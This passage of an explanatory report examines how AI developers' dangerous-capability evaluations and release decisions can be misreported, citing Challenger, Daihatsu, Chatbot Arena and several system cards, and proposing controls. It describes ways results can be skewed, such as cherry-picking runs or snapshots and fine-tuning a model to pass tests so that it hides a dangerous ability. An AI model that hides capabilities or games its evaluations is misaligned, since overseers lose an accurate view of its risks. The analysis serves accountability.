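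David Robinson was closer to the written results than any other named critic. He led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, covering 12 launches before he resigned in October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company, sprinting between launches, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* also quotes OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That reply has some support, since the company had by then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Robinson's account is strong evidence about the pace of the work, but neither that article nor Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports him accusing anyone of falsifying a system card.

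Other testimony is less specific. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned that February, described safety work done to meet a shipping date as "rushed and not very solid". He left before the GPT-4o launch, so he must have been referring to earlier products.

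The most serious claim, that one AI developer was gaming its evaluations, has the weakest support. It is the judgement of a person with "direct knowledge" cited in the State Department report, which the company Gladstone AI wrote after speaking to more than 200 experts. Gladstone explains that a developer that knows the questions in advance can fine-tune a model to pass them, and that this more easily teaches the model to hide a dangerous ability than to lose it. But Gladstone named neither the person nor the company, so no one could reply specifically, and Perrigo got no immediate comment from the four large developers he contacted.

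Nearly all the named critics worked at OpenAI. That may reflect conditions at OpenAI, or how many journalists cover it. Kokotajlo, one of its harshest critics, told the Times that other AI companies were not much better.

### How a tester might justify it

Even under these pressures, an honest person needs a reason that seems good at the time to write something false. The easiest reason is that the model would have passed anyway. According to the Post, GPT-4o's testers expected it to pass, and they may well have been right. But if everyone thinks they already know the result, the test starts to look like paperwork, and a gap in it seems harmless.

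Staff and managers may also believe that the company can fix any problem later. OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. There are sensible arguments for this, since real users find faults that testers miss. Robinson complained that this culture starts from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". Someone with that outlook could see leaving a doubtful result out of a report as postponing a repair rather than hiding a danger.

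A tester may also think that a delay would only help a less careful rival win the market, or that the threshold was badly chosen. Both could be true, and they would be reasons to change the launch plan or the threshold openly, but they don't justify misreporting the score. These are simply the most obvious arguments, and no public evidence shows that an AI developer's staff have used any of them to excuse a false report.

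### Deliberate calculation or gradual drift

Scholars of corporate wrongdoing have long used the term "amoral calculator" for a manager who weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the likelihood and consequences of getting caught. At an AI developer, such a manager might hide a dangerous score because a month's delay would cost more than a fine. The maximum fine under SB 53 would be negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

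The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed a different explanation, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. People depart from a safety standard once, for reasons that seem sound. When nothing bad happens, the departure becomes the new standard, and they measure the next departure against it. An organisation can therefore come to take a large risk without anyone deciding to do so.

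The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The gas wasn't supposed to damage the rings, but from 1981 onwards engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol found eroded rings after some flights. They analysed the damage and concluded that it was within a safety margin. When worse erosion appeared, they could compare it with their records of earlier flights that had been safe despite eroded rings. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol engineers argued against launching the next morning. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

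Engineers had once been required to show that a flight was safe, but by that evening they had to show that it was unsafe, and they had too little data on cold weather to do so. Vaughan concluded that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed the launch was safe.

Sincere people can produce a false safety report. Suppose a developer's staff normally allow three weeks for testing. They cut it to one for an urgent launch, note the exception, and see no harm result. One week then becomes the starting point for the next schedule. Two years later, an engineer writes in a system card that the model had "thorough" testing. The engineer believes this, but it could still mislead readers.

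Investigators with access to internal records could often tell calculated misrepresentation from gradual drift. A calculating manager's private view of the danger would differ from the public one, and the manager would try to keep it out of writing. After a long drift, the internal and public accounts would largely agree, and the files would contain a series of exceptions, each with its reasons. Heavier fines might deter a calculating manager but would do little about drift, because the people involved don't think they are breaking a rule.

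GPT-4o could have been the start of such a drift. But staff complained, and the preparedness team's representative later recalled the verdict as "Let's not do it again". People whose standards have already drifted don't usually say that. The executives' reported answer in 2026 suggests that the schedule still outweighed staff objections. However, those objections concerned the monitoring of tests rather than the time allowed for them, so the answer doesn't show that OpenAI had come to accept the shorter week.

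### Applying Challenger to AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are drifting in Vaughan's sense. They draw on Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and take four mechanisms from the literature on such failures:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle.
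- Past success gives false assurance about the next decision.
- Structural secrecy, which comes from the ordinary division of labour, keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Outside oversight loses its independence as regulators and companies grow closer.

They find all four at AI developers, and conclude that a company could complete every step of its safety process and still fail.

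The most convincing argument is about past success. When a model passes its evaluations and causes no visible harm, people tend to trust both the model and the evaluations more. Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, heard this worry from staff in 2024 and compared it to Russian roulette: "we pulled the trigger, and hey, we're fine, so let's pull the trigger again." An uneventful release is weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe, particularly when the harm would be rare.

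Other parts rest on weak evidence. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has already reversed at AI developers, but the works they cite include a 2016 theoretical model of AI races and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, both of which predate the safety frameworks and release gates that the claim is about. They also cite researchers who resigned publicly as evidence of structural secrecy, but people who leave in protest are not a random sample of staff.

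The choice of cases limits what they can show. Suppose 100 organisations work under production pressure and grow confident from past success, and three of them have a disaster. Anyone who studies only those three will find both conditions every time, even though the other 97 had them too and came to no harm. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how the dynamics work, but not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in all five industries it covered, but this is unsurprising because the review gathered studies that had applied the concept.

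Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their comparison with NASA. Engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear what counts as an anomaly in an AI model. AI developers also know more about their risks than NASA did, and publish a good deal about them. The most important weakness is that revised frameworks and departing researchers are as consistent with a company that is learning as with one that is drifting. To tell these apart, Barkett and colleagues propose coding every revision of the frameworks. If a company is learning, the changes should follow new safety findings, whereas if it is drifting, the rules should loosen after competitive events. The test is sensible but hard to run, because a rival's launch often brings new safety findings.

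### A laboratory experiment and a car maker

There is better evidence that targets make people misreport, though none of it comes from AI. Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma tested this in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004). They had students make words from sets of letters, then check their own work and report how many they had made. Some students only had to do their best. Others had a specific target, and some of those earned money for reaching it. The researchers could compare the number each student reported with the words the student had made.

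Students who missed a target were more likely to overstate their results than students who were only asked to do their best, whether or not money was offered. The effect was particularly strong among those who narrowly missed the target.

A capability threshold is also a specific target, except that the developer usually hopes to stay under it. The experiment suggests that a score of 21 or 22 against a threshold of 20 is more tempting to adjust than a score of 35. It also suggests that removing bonuses wouldn't remove the temptation, since a target alone was enough to create it. If developers published numerical thresholds and every score, outsiders could look for a suspicious cluster of results just below the threshold, but developers currently publish too few of either.

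Other features of the experiment apply less well to AI testers. The students worked alone on a word game, believed nobody would check, and could hurt no one by claiming an extra word. AI testers work with colleagues, their work is logged, and they have a professional interest in the risk they are measuring. Those who care about that risk may be less willing to cheat than the students were, and they have far more to lose if caught.

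Daihatsu, a Japanese car maker owned by Toyota, is an example of a company where staff misreported tests. In April 2023 it disclosed irregularities in side-collision tests and appointed an independent committee to investigate. That December the committee reported 174 further irregularities across 25 types of test, affecting 64 vehicle models and three engines, some of them sold under other brands. The oldest dated from 1989. In 143 cases staff had put false statements in test reports, in 28 they had improperly modified or adjusted the vehicle or test set-up, and in three they had manipulated the original data. In some crash tests, for example, a timer rather than the car's own sensor set off the airbags.

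The committee largely blamed an extremely tight and rigid development schedule. Certification tests came near the end, when earlier delays had used up the spare time, and staff felt that a car had to pass at the first attempt. Managers left the testing to frontline staff and knew little about what those staff were doing. Nobody checked the work properly, some staff understood the regulations poorly, and respect for the tests had declined. The committee held Daihatsu's executives most responsible, because they had pushed for short development times without considering what this might lead staff to do.

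Each explanation fits part of the Daihatsu case. Someone who writes down a result that a test didn't produce knows it is false, so this was not a sincere error like the one behind Challenger. But a practice that lasts for decades has also become normal to the people who keep it up, and executives didn't need to order it. Staff may also have found it easy to excuse, since Daihatsu later reported that nearly all the vehicles it rechecked met the legal standards.

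An AI developer is vulnerable in the same way if it puts safety tests at the end of a fixed schedule and treats a pass as a formality, as some staff felt OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Managers who can't follow a technical test are no more able to notice a problem than Daihatsu's managers were. But Daihatsu had to satisfy a government that set the tests and could withhold approval, so when a car failed, staff had to either accept a delay or cheat. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds, so under the same pressure they can call a score inconclusive, reinterpret an ambiguous rule or revise the framework, and they have much less need to falsify a result.

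## Where testing procedures leave room to misreport

Even a tester with a motive and an excuse needs an opportunity to misreport. This requires both discretion over the result and a lack of anyone able to check it, and it grows with each. A tester who can choose between five set-ups has plenty of discretion, but can't do much with it if colleagues see every run. Working alone gives a tester just as little opportunity if the only task is to run a fixed program that publishes its own score.

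AI testing methods are new, so testers have to make many choices that no standard covers, and few outsiders can repeat a test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, or "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

### Choices that can change a result

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes many of these choices. Anthropic often took the cautious option. A developer that took the less cautious one could make a worrying result look reassuring without reporting a false number.

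A developer must first choose which version of the model to test. Training produces a series of saved versions, called snapshots, and Anthropic found that some did better on biology and others on cybersecurity or autonomy. For many of its tests of dangerous abilities, it reported the highest score from any snapshot. A less careful developer could test a weak snapshot and report the result as the released model's score.

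Testers also decide how much effort to put into elicitation. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make machine-learning code run faster, and Anthropic's threshold was a 300-fold speed-up. The model reached a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and organises its work. That was more than double its result with the standard scaffold, which must therefore have been below 214. A tester who used only the standard scaffold would have truthfully reported that the model was well under the threshold.

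Time limits have a similar effect on trials with people. Anthropic asked experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus and counted their critical failures, out of a possible 18. Those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and those using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. But Anthropic disclosed that the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so the newer model may look less helpful only because its users had less time.

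The number of attempts can matter even more. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic ran 30 trials of each automated test of AI research ability and in most cases reported the maximum. Reporting the maximum is the cautious choice for a test of dangerous ability, because an average would look more reassuring.

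Discarding some runs is legitimate, provided the team also checks favourable results for faults. After publishing the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found 11 answers on a web-search test that the model had reached in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still answered five correctly. The overall score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

Finally, whoever interprets a threshold may also be able to change it. In earlier rounds of the virus trial, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important warning. For Opus 4.6, after consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model now has to help people much more before it triggers the warning. The change didn't affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose score of 6.6 was above both figures, but a score of 3 would have triggered the warning only under the old threshold. If a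 threshold is vague, a developer can reinterpret it without changing it. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often describe tolerable risk with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. OpenAI's disputed reading of its own safeguard rule for GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much can depend on wording.

### How picking one run changes the odds

Suppose a model is dangerous and a test flags it in 80% of runs. A team that runs the test once and reports the result has a 20% chance of publishing a clean report. Now suppose the team tries five configurations, such as different prompts or tool settings, whose results are independent, and reports only the most favourable. The report will be clean unless all five runs flag the model, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance of a clean report is therefore about 67%.

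| Configurations tried | Chance that at least one is clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

A team that sincerely suspects a fault in the set-up after each flag, changes it and stops at the first clean result is as likely to get one as a team that planned to retest until it passed.

Selection also makes a clean report less informative. Suppose a single run wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time and wrongly clears a dangerous one 20% of the time. With one run, a safe model is 4.75 times as likely as a dangerous one to get a clean report. If the team reports only the best of five runs, a safe model almost always gets a clean report, but a dangerous one gets it 67% of the time, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. The reader then learns very little from the report, even though it contains no false statements.

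Real configurations are rarely independent, since they test the same model. If all five always agreed, trying more than one would gain nothing. The true figure in a case like this will usually lie between 20% and 67%.

A team can remove the gain by declaring its plan in advance. If it names the third configuration before running any of them, it can't substitute one of the other four, and the chance of a clean report goes back to 20%. Reporting every run also works, because readers will then see four flags out of five on average, and the chance that they see none is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But the team still needs to say beforehand how it will interpret a mixed result. If a single flag out of five counts as a fail, a safe model will wrongly fail 23% of the time, and the team could cite that rate to justify ignoring a single flag after seeing the results.

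### Selective submission on a public leaderboard

The best measurements of this effect come from rankings of general ability rather than safety tests. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other.

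Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test many private variants on the Arena and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Each score is a noisy estimate of a model's quality, so the highest of several will, on average, overstate that quality. To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

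In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. LMArena was right that this is ordinary noise, but a developer that publishes only the higher score is taking advantage of that noise. LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and LMArena pointed out that this figure depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Their paper also gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. By LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which on the usual scale means winning roughly 51.6% of votes instead of 50%.

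LMArena added that the gain disappears as new users vote. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. It also planned to mark some scores as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so their study establishes that Meta could select among them but not how much it gained.

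New votes on a released model amount to an independent re-test. A safety score in a system card isn't checked against new data in this way, so an inflated or deflated score can go uncorrected for as long as the card remains published.

LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if they then release it. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the Maverick model on the Arena was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", not the version that developers could download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had used the correct name, but that there was no notice that the results didn't apply to the public version. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, according to *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026).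 LMArena then scored the public version, which did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as AiNews reported.

Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and that this was "a chat-optimised version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena" (quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*). Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained the model on test questions, was "simply not true", The Decoder reported.

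Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His claim goes further than Meta has acknowledged, and he made it in a newspaper interview rather than under oath, as he was leaving to start his own company. But Meta's reply confirms that the Arena score belonged to a special version.

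The same methods would work just as well for pushing a score down on a test of dangerous ability.

### When staff opinion settles a threshold

Developers rely more on judgement when their models become too capable for the tests. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so the company could no longer use them to show that the model was below its AI R&D-4 threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. To judge whether Opus 4.6 had done so, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

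The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Some of the five who said it was likely or already possible had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each of them either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic summarised the survey as finding that "0 of 16" believed the model could be made into such a replacement.

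Anthropic had a sensible reason to ask these five what they meant, but it contacted only the people whose answers were worrying. If some of them had misunderstood the question, some of the other eleven may have too, and their mistakes would have stayed in the total. Anthropic also hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. It wrote that it would "broadly expect" many, which leaves open whether five out of 16 would have been enough.

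The results also depended on who was surveyed. Anthropic had used an internal survey for Opus 4.5, and its earlier surveys had concentrated on the staff who used the models most. This time it deliberately included others, whose estimates of how much the model sped up their work were more modest. Anthropic argued that heavy users might distort the picture because their work is unusually easy to automate, but admitted that people need experience with a model to judge it. Both points are reasonable, and a company could use either to justify choosing the sample that gives the result it wants.

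The non-profit METR examined the survey more closely because Anthropic relied on it again in a broader risk report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR therefore considered it inaccurate to write that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It expected Anthropic to correct the wording, and dropped the objection from its updated review.

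METR found further problems with the survey's design. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so someone who saw a 45% chance gave the same answer as someone who saw none. Staff learned from the survey's title and introduction that it would help rule the next safety level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though largely because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without trouble of this kind.

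This looks more like a careless summary than an attempt to deceive. Anthropic published the original split of 11, three and two in the system card, and called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also prepared the sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, and already had the required security in place, so a different verdict would have changed little in practice. Still, thezvi's reaction to the use of an employee survey in *Claude Opus 4.6*, "Yikes", is understandable. The respondents worked for the company whose model they were judging, and private conversations reduced the number of worrying answers from five to zero.

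Anthropic's later system cards rely heavily on comparisons between models. In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond its most capable model, and in September it compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 to decide whether Opus 5.5 reached the biological threshold. A comparison is easier to check than an opinion, but it only shows that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, so if the company misjudged the old model, it will misjudge the new one too.

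### Edits between the test and the published text

Editing can also obscure a result after testers have written it up. Suppose they write that a model "gave working instructions in six of 20 attempts", and an editor changes this to "sometimes gave potentially relevant information". The new sentence is true, but a reader can no longer tell how worrying the result was.

Lawyers have proper reasons to edit safety research. For example, they protect participants' privacy and stop engineers who don't understand a law from declaring that the company has broken it. But they also represent the company, which may prefer a vague record.

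The best-known claims of this kind concern Meta's virtual-reality products rather than AI models. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that four current and former employees had given documents to Congress. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on harm to children. They said the company tightened its rules after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research in 2021. Lawyers then allegedly suggested that researchers either involve them in sensitive studies, so that attorney–client privilege would protect the communications, or describe findings vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, repeated the main claims in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Meta denied suppressing research. It said the claims relied on selected documents that gave a false picture, and that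 since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division.

A company can approve many studies and still soften the worst findings. Only the successive drafts could show whether this happened. Attorney–client privilege can make these drafts hard to obtain, although in American law it protects communications with lawyers rather than the underlying facts.

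AI developers have tried some ways of making edits easier to check. Anthropic redacted parts of its report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, but gave the full text to its internal Stress-Testing Team and made it available to technical staff more broadly, so they could read any cut they suspected of hiding bad news. METR reviewed two versions of the same report and promised to update its review if changes in the final public text affected its opinions (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

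These checks depend on the reviewer's freedom to publish. When METR reviewed the staff survey, Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants such rights to cover only redactions in future.

### Controls inside the testing process

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person or team can both produce a result and approve it. If one engineer runs a test and another scores the transcripts, neither can easily fabricate a result alone. Anthropic already does some of this. The teams that tested Opus 4.6 wrote a report, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised it. Separation fails if the people involved collude or if one manager can put pressure on all of them. It also requires more skilled staff, when few people understand these tests, and every handover uses up days of a short schedule.

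Automation creates a new problem for this control. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, working under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own tests and to analyse the results. The company didn't think this posed a significant risk, but warned that teams might come to accept code changes they don't fully understand. A developer could use a different model for this work, though debugging would be slower if that model is less capable.

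A fixed test plan prevents selective reporting. Before the first run, the team records which model, settings and number of attempts it will use, when it may discard a run, and how it will interpret the score. It then reports every planned run. Singh and colleagues propose a similar rule for Chatbot Arena that would stop developers from withdrawing a score after submitting a model.

There is some evidence from medicine that registering outcomes in advance works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, including ordinary medical care, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

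The main drawback of a fixed test plan is its rigidity. The most worrying result in Anthropic's research tests came from an experimental scaffold, which a strict plan might have excluded. A better rule would let testers add runs if they label them as unplanned, but never remove any.

Tamper-evident logs make it hard to change a result undetected after the test. The system gives each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes a score of 22 to 18, that entry's fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The developer can give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, without revealing the log's contents, so that nobody can recalculate the fingerprints undetected. This exposes altered scores and deleted runs, but not runs that were never logged.

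Logging has to start automatically, and testers must not be able to turn it off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a single internal setting that switched off both the blocking of harmful content and the record of it, so nobody could find the flagged chats later without going back to the raw transcripts. The case concerned safeguards rather than test results, but a test log that could be switched off in the same way would be of little use. Good logs are also expensive to store and protect, because they may contain dangerous instructions or private data.

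Version matching would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4. The developer records a fingerprint of the model it tested, along with the scaffold, instructions and safeguards, and compares this record with what it releases. If they differ, it has to repeat the test or explain why the old result still applies. This stops a developer from passing off one model's score as another's. The drawback is that developers keep adjusting models and safeguards before and after launch, and each change could require more testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should include the conditions under which they hold, and should expire automatically when those conditions change. A developer could treat its own test results the same way, and exempt small changes under a rule it sets in advance.

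Signed dissent addresses overstated conclusions and false claims about review. Everyone who helped interpret a result signs the conclusion or writes a short objection, and the objections stay attached to the report as it moves up the company. A manager then can't tell executives that the experts all agreed when two didn't. In the Opus 4.6 survey, signed dissent would have meant keeping the five original answers beside the revised ones, with each person's explanation of the change. But staff may fear for their jobs if they sign an objection, and the company may fear that a court will read the objection after an accident. If those fears keep people quiet, a report with signatures and no objections will make a doubtful result look safer than it is.

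## Who decides on a release and what they are told

A signed objection is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Four kinds of power matter when a developer decides whether to release a model, and companies often don't distinguish them clearly in their published documents. An adviser can recommend a decision but can't enforce it. An approver must agree before the release goes ahead. Someone with a veto can stop a release that others have approved, and someone with an override can reverse another person's decision, including a veto.

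A manager who wants to release a dangerous model can get it past someone with a veto by keeping quiet, because the release goes ahead unless that person objects. If the release instead needs that person's approval, keeping quiet leaves the model unreleased, so the manager has to make some statement about it, which others can later check.

### Who holds each power at five developers

The table below is based on the 2025 versions of five safety frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Developers have since revised some of these.

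| Developer | Advises | Approves | Can stop or reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board of directors and its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Safety staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Board, through its authority over the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and evaluation staff | "Appropriate" governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | Unclear |
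| Meta | Research and product teams, with specialist reviewers | A leadership team | No separate body named |
| xAI | "Risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular dangers | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations before deployment, according to a company statement that Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, cited in a letter to Altman. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without waiting for their advice.

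The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, has more formal power but is further removed from the tests. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of its four members (Fortune, 2024), so he would have helped oversee his own release decisions. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that he left the committee that September. OpenAI said then that the committee could delay a release. In 2025 Delaware's attorney general, who was reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, secured a condition that the committee could halt a release even where the company's thresholds allowed it. But the committee still depends largely on executives to tell it when a release should be stopped.

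Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the senior employee in charge of its safety framework. The officer and the chief executive approve releases jointly, so either can block one, but the officer works for a company that the chief executive runs. Under the 2025 policy, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic. It can elect a majority of the company's directors, and so change who oversees the chief executive, but it has no vote on individual releases. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

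The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises most of these arrangements. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. On governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so a tester could accurately report an alarming score without anyone being required to act on it.

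These grades are rough measures of release authority, because the same category also covers company structure and whistleblowing. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so some procedures that seem to be missing may exist but be unpublished.

A reasonable defence of OpenAI's arrangement is that one person who makes the final decision is clearly responsible for it, whereas a committee can spread the blame. Even if the Safety Advisory Group had a veto, leadership could replace its members. A simpler reform would leave the final decision with the chief executive but require them to record each decision that goes against the group's advice and send it, with the reasons, to the board's committee.

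### What a summary leaves out

Executives and directors rarely read transcripts. An evaluation team might condense them into 60 pages, of which the Safety Advisory Group might read ten pages, the chief executive one page, and the board's committee a single line. If an important caveat has a 90% chance of being kept in each of these four rounds of shortening, it has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of reaching the committee. The committee would miss it about a third of the time even if everyone involved was honest.

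Someone who wants to mislead the committee can do it at one of these steps, and the reader of a summary can't tell a lie from an ordinary omission. This may have happened to OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on Keach Hagey's reporting, Altman told them that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. If that account is right, the directors couldn't have detected the problem from what they heard. They needed to see the joint committee's records or talk to one of its members.

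The account doesn't establish what Altman believed when he spoke, and he has denied misleading people in business. Whether he was lying or mistaken, the remedy is for the committee that approves a release to send its decision directly to the directors, instead of relying on the executive who wants the release to report it.

### Murati's testimony about a claimed exemption

The joint committee, called the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed new models before release and was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Mira Murati testified about it in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its non-profit purpose. Jurors in Oakland, California, saw her recorded deposition on 6 May 2026.

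*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No." After speaking to Altman, she had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and later became its chief strategy officer. She testified that the two men had given different accounts, and that she sent the model for review as a precaution.

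A manager who falsely claims that a model is exempt from review can do more damage than one who changes a score, because the reviewers never see the model. With a changed score, they still have a report and may notice that it doesn't fit the transcripts. A spoken exemption may also leave no record. In this case, Murati prevented the problem by asking the supposed source of the exemption. A company could require such confirmation every time by accepting an exemption only if the lawyer who granted it signs it and sends it to the reviewers.

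Murati is a strong witness in some respects, because she took part in both conversations and spoke under oath. She also had a reason to be critical, since she runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. But her testimony wasn't uniformly hostile. She called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that she had wanted him to remain chief executive.

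Her testimony is stronger evidence that Altman's statement was wrong than that he knew it was wrong. He could have misunderstood Kwon, or repeated advice about a different model. Showing that he lied, or didn't care whether the statement was true, would take evidence of what Kwon had told him beforehand.

According to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further and alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely telling others that it didn't need one. If Molo meant the model Murati described, his claim conflicts with her testimony that she sent it for review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a non-profit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. However, Schizer was assuming that Molo would prove the facts, and Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500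 an hour.

### GPT-4 in India

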